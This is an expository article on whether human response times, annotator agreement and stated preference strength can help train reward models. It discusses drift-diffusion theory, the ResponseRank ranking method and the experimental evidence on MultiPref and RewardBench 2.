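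Response times can show which option is better if people choose faster when they perceive a larger difference. In the example, the person would then choose B quickly and A slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A must be at least as good as B if the person chooses A at least as often as B within every possible time limit. The example fails this test because a short time limit would include only choices of B.

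If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared. Suppose people choose C over A 80% of the time and C over B 80% of the time, but take longer when the alternative is A. This suggests that C's advantage over A is smaller, and so that A is better than B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare the response times at the (1 − p)/p percentile of the choices of C, where p is the probability of choosing C. Here that is the 25th percentile. By symmetry, the perceived difference between C and the alternative is above twice its average as often as it is below zero, which is 20% of the time. The differences above twice the average produce the fastest quarter of the choices of C, so the slowest time in that quarter corresponds to exactly twice the average difference.

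These results rely on an assumption about speed instead of one about noise, which nobody can observe. The assumption is fairly safe in the test with deadlines because that test uses repeated choices between the same two options, but reward model data rarely contain repeats. Ranking options that nobody has compared requires the link between difference and speed to be the same for every pair. Reading time breaks this link, because at four words a second an extra 100 words add 25 seconds, however easy the choice is.

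### Training on response times

Response times help most when people nearly all choose the same option, because a few extra votes then add little information about the size of the gap in value between the two options. We can calculate how much they help under the drift-diffusion model, using the formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025). With the decision threshold a set to 1 and a gap of 1, people choose the better option 88% of the time, and a timed choice gives as much information about the gap as about 1.8 untimed ones. With a gap of 3, they choose it 99.8% of the time, and a timed choice gives as much information as about 34 untimed ones.

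*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* applies this to a preference bandit, a program that asks someone to compare options and tries to find their favourite within a time limit. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three datasets and simulated their answers. Programs that used the ratio of average choice to average time picked the wrong option less often than those that used only choices. Since the fitted model generated the answers, these tests can't show what happens when real people behave differently from the model. The paper warns that crowdworkers' times may be unreliable because their attention varies.

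The ratio equals gap/a, so it ranks one person's options correctly, but pooling it across annotators would give hasty annotators more influence than cautious ones with the same gap. In the table, the hasty and cautious annotators with a gap of 1 have ratios of 2.0 and 0.67, respectively. Using choices alone has the opposite effect, because their log odds are 1 and 3, respectively.

A reward model also needs a way to use times when each pair has only one choice. A network can predict the average time for each pair, but an error in this prediction would distort the gap. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use the loss

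(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − t × gap)²,

where Y is +1 or −1 for the choice, T is the actual time, t is the predicted average time and r₀ is a first estimate of the gap from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The gap that minimizes the average loss for a pair is off by the error in t times the error in r₀, divided by t. It is therefore exactly right if either estimate is right. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the average time is 0.76, but the network predicts 0.60. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time would give a gap of 1.27. If r₀ is 0.8, this loss gives 1.05.

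For linear rewards, the estimation error provably grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when learning from choices and response times. Experiments agree with the theory, but all the response times are simulated. In the test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated images, an existing reward model also determined the choices. The method assumes that everyone has the same rewards.

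Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested real human response times in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The data came from 42 people who chose between options that each contained two foods, one of which they would receive at random. Given 16 examples from a person it hadn't trained on, the model correctly predicted 70.5% of choices when the examples included response times and 63.1% when they didn't. This is encouraging, but participants could recognize a snack at a glance, so the result may not carry over to annotators who spend most of their time reading.

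### Sorting comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* offers a more cautious way to use such signals. It assumes only that a signal sorts comparisons roughly by strength within some group, such as the comparisons that one annotator made. A slow reader's times then never compete with a fast reader's. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator.
2. Sort each group by the signal, with the strongest preference first. For response times, this means the fastest choice first.
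3. Put an anchor with a fixed value of 0 at the end of each list.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings probable under the Plackett-Luce model, using each comparison's reward gap as its score.

For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, where the first has the stronger signal, the probability of the ranking is

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

Gaps of 2 and 1 give 49%, while gaps of 1 and 2 give 22%, so training favours a larger gap for the comparison with the stronger signal. The anchor contributes the 1 in each denominator and keeps the gaps from becoming negative. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes σ(d), which is ordinary Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

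The paper also introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which measures how well a reward model has learned the sizes of the gaps between rewards. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true distance between their rewards with the predicted distance, ignoring which item is better. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a model gives them 0, 2 and 3. The order is correct, but the distances 1, 2 and 3 have become 2, 1 and 3, so the correlation is only 0.5. A model that gave 0, −1 and −3 would score 1, the maximum, despite getting every preference backwards, so the measure can supplement accuracy but not replace it. It also requires the true rewards, which real preference data don't contain.

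In simulations with choices and times from a drift-diffusion model, Bradley-Terry had a distance correlation of 0.50 and *ResponseRank* 0.56. When times followed the gaps more closely, the figures were 0.53 and 0.68. Bradley-Terry's scores are well above zero because the simulated annotators' choices were equally noisy. *ResponseRank* needed grouping to do better than Bradley-Terry, which ignores the times. When the researchers ranked the times of fast and slow annotators together, *ResponseRank*'s correlation fell to 0.33 and 0.38 in the two simulations.

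They then tried three signals on the human labels in MultiPref and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Stated strength, which was either "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time didn't help. MultiPref's annotators also had to grade their preferences and give reasons, and the recorded times may include this extra work.

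The reward model that used agreement to measure preference strength matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. The saving is smaller for a developer who normally collects one label per pair, because measuring agreement takes several labels per pair.

### Strong preferences or clean labels?

The gain from agreement doesn't show that the reward model learned preference strength. Agreement is another choice frequency, and all four annotators would agree on both the spelling fix and the medical correction.

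Agreement may help simply because it marks the labels most likely to be right. Suppose the preference is equally strong in every pair and each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time. Differences in agreement then can't reflect differences in strength, but the majority still picks the worse answer in only 3% of 4–0 votes, compared with 16% of 3–1 votes.

*ResponseRank* gives the cleaner labels more influence. When both gaps in a group of two are zero, the loss pushes up the higher-ranked comparison's gap with a slope of 0.67 and the other's with a slope of 0.17, whereas Bradley-Terry would use a slope of 0.5 for each. Ranking a 4–0 vote above a 3–1 vote therefore gives the 4–0 vote four times as much influence at the start of training, which could improve accuracy even if all the gaps were equal. The paper notes that strength signals may help by giving noisy preferences less weight.

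This could also explain why stated strength helped so little, since one annotator's "clear" predicts other people's choices less reliably than agreement does. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model favours the right answer, and clean labels help with that whether or not the gaps are the right size. Agreement's better result is therefore not evidence that it measures strength better than annotators' own reports do.

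To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could train three reward models on the same pairs: ordinary Bradley-Terry, a version that uses agreement only to give cleaner labels more weight, and *ResponseRank*. The developer would then compare each model's reward gaps on new pairs with prices from a separate group of people. The third model should match the prices better than the second if ranking by agreement also gives the model information about strength, and about equally well if agreement only marks clean labels. The most useful test pairs would be those where every annotator agrees but the prices differ widely, such as the spelling fix and the medical correction.
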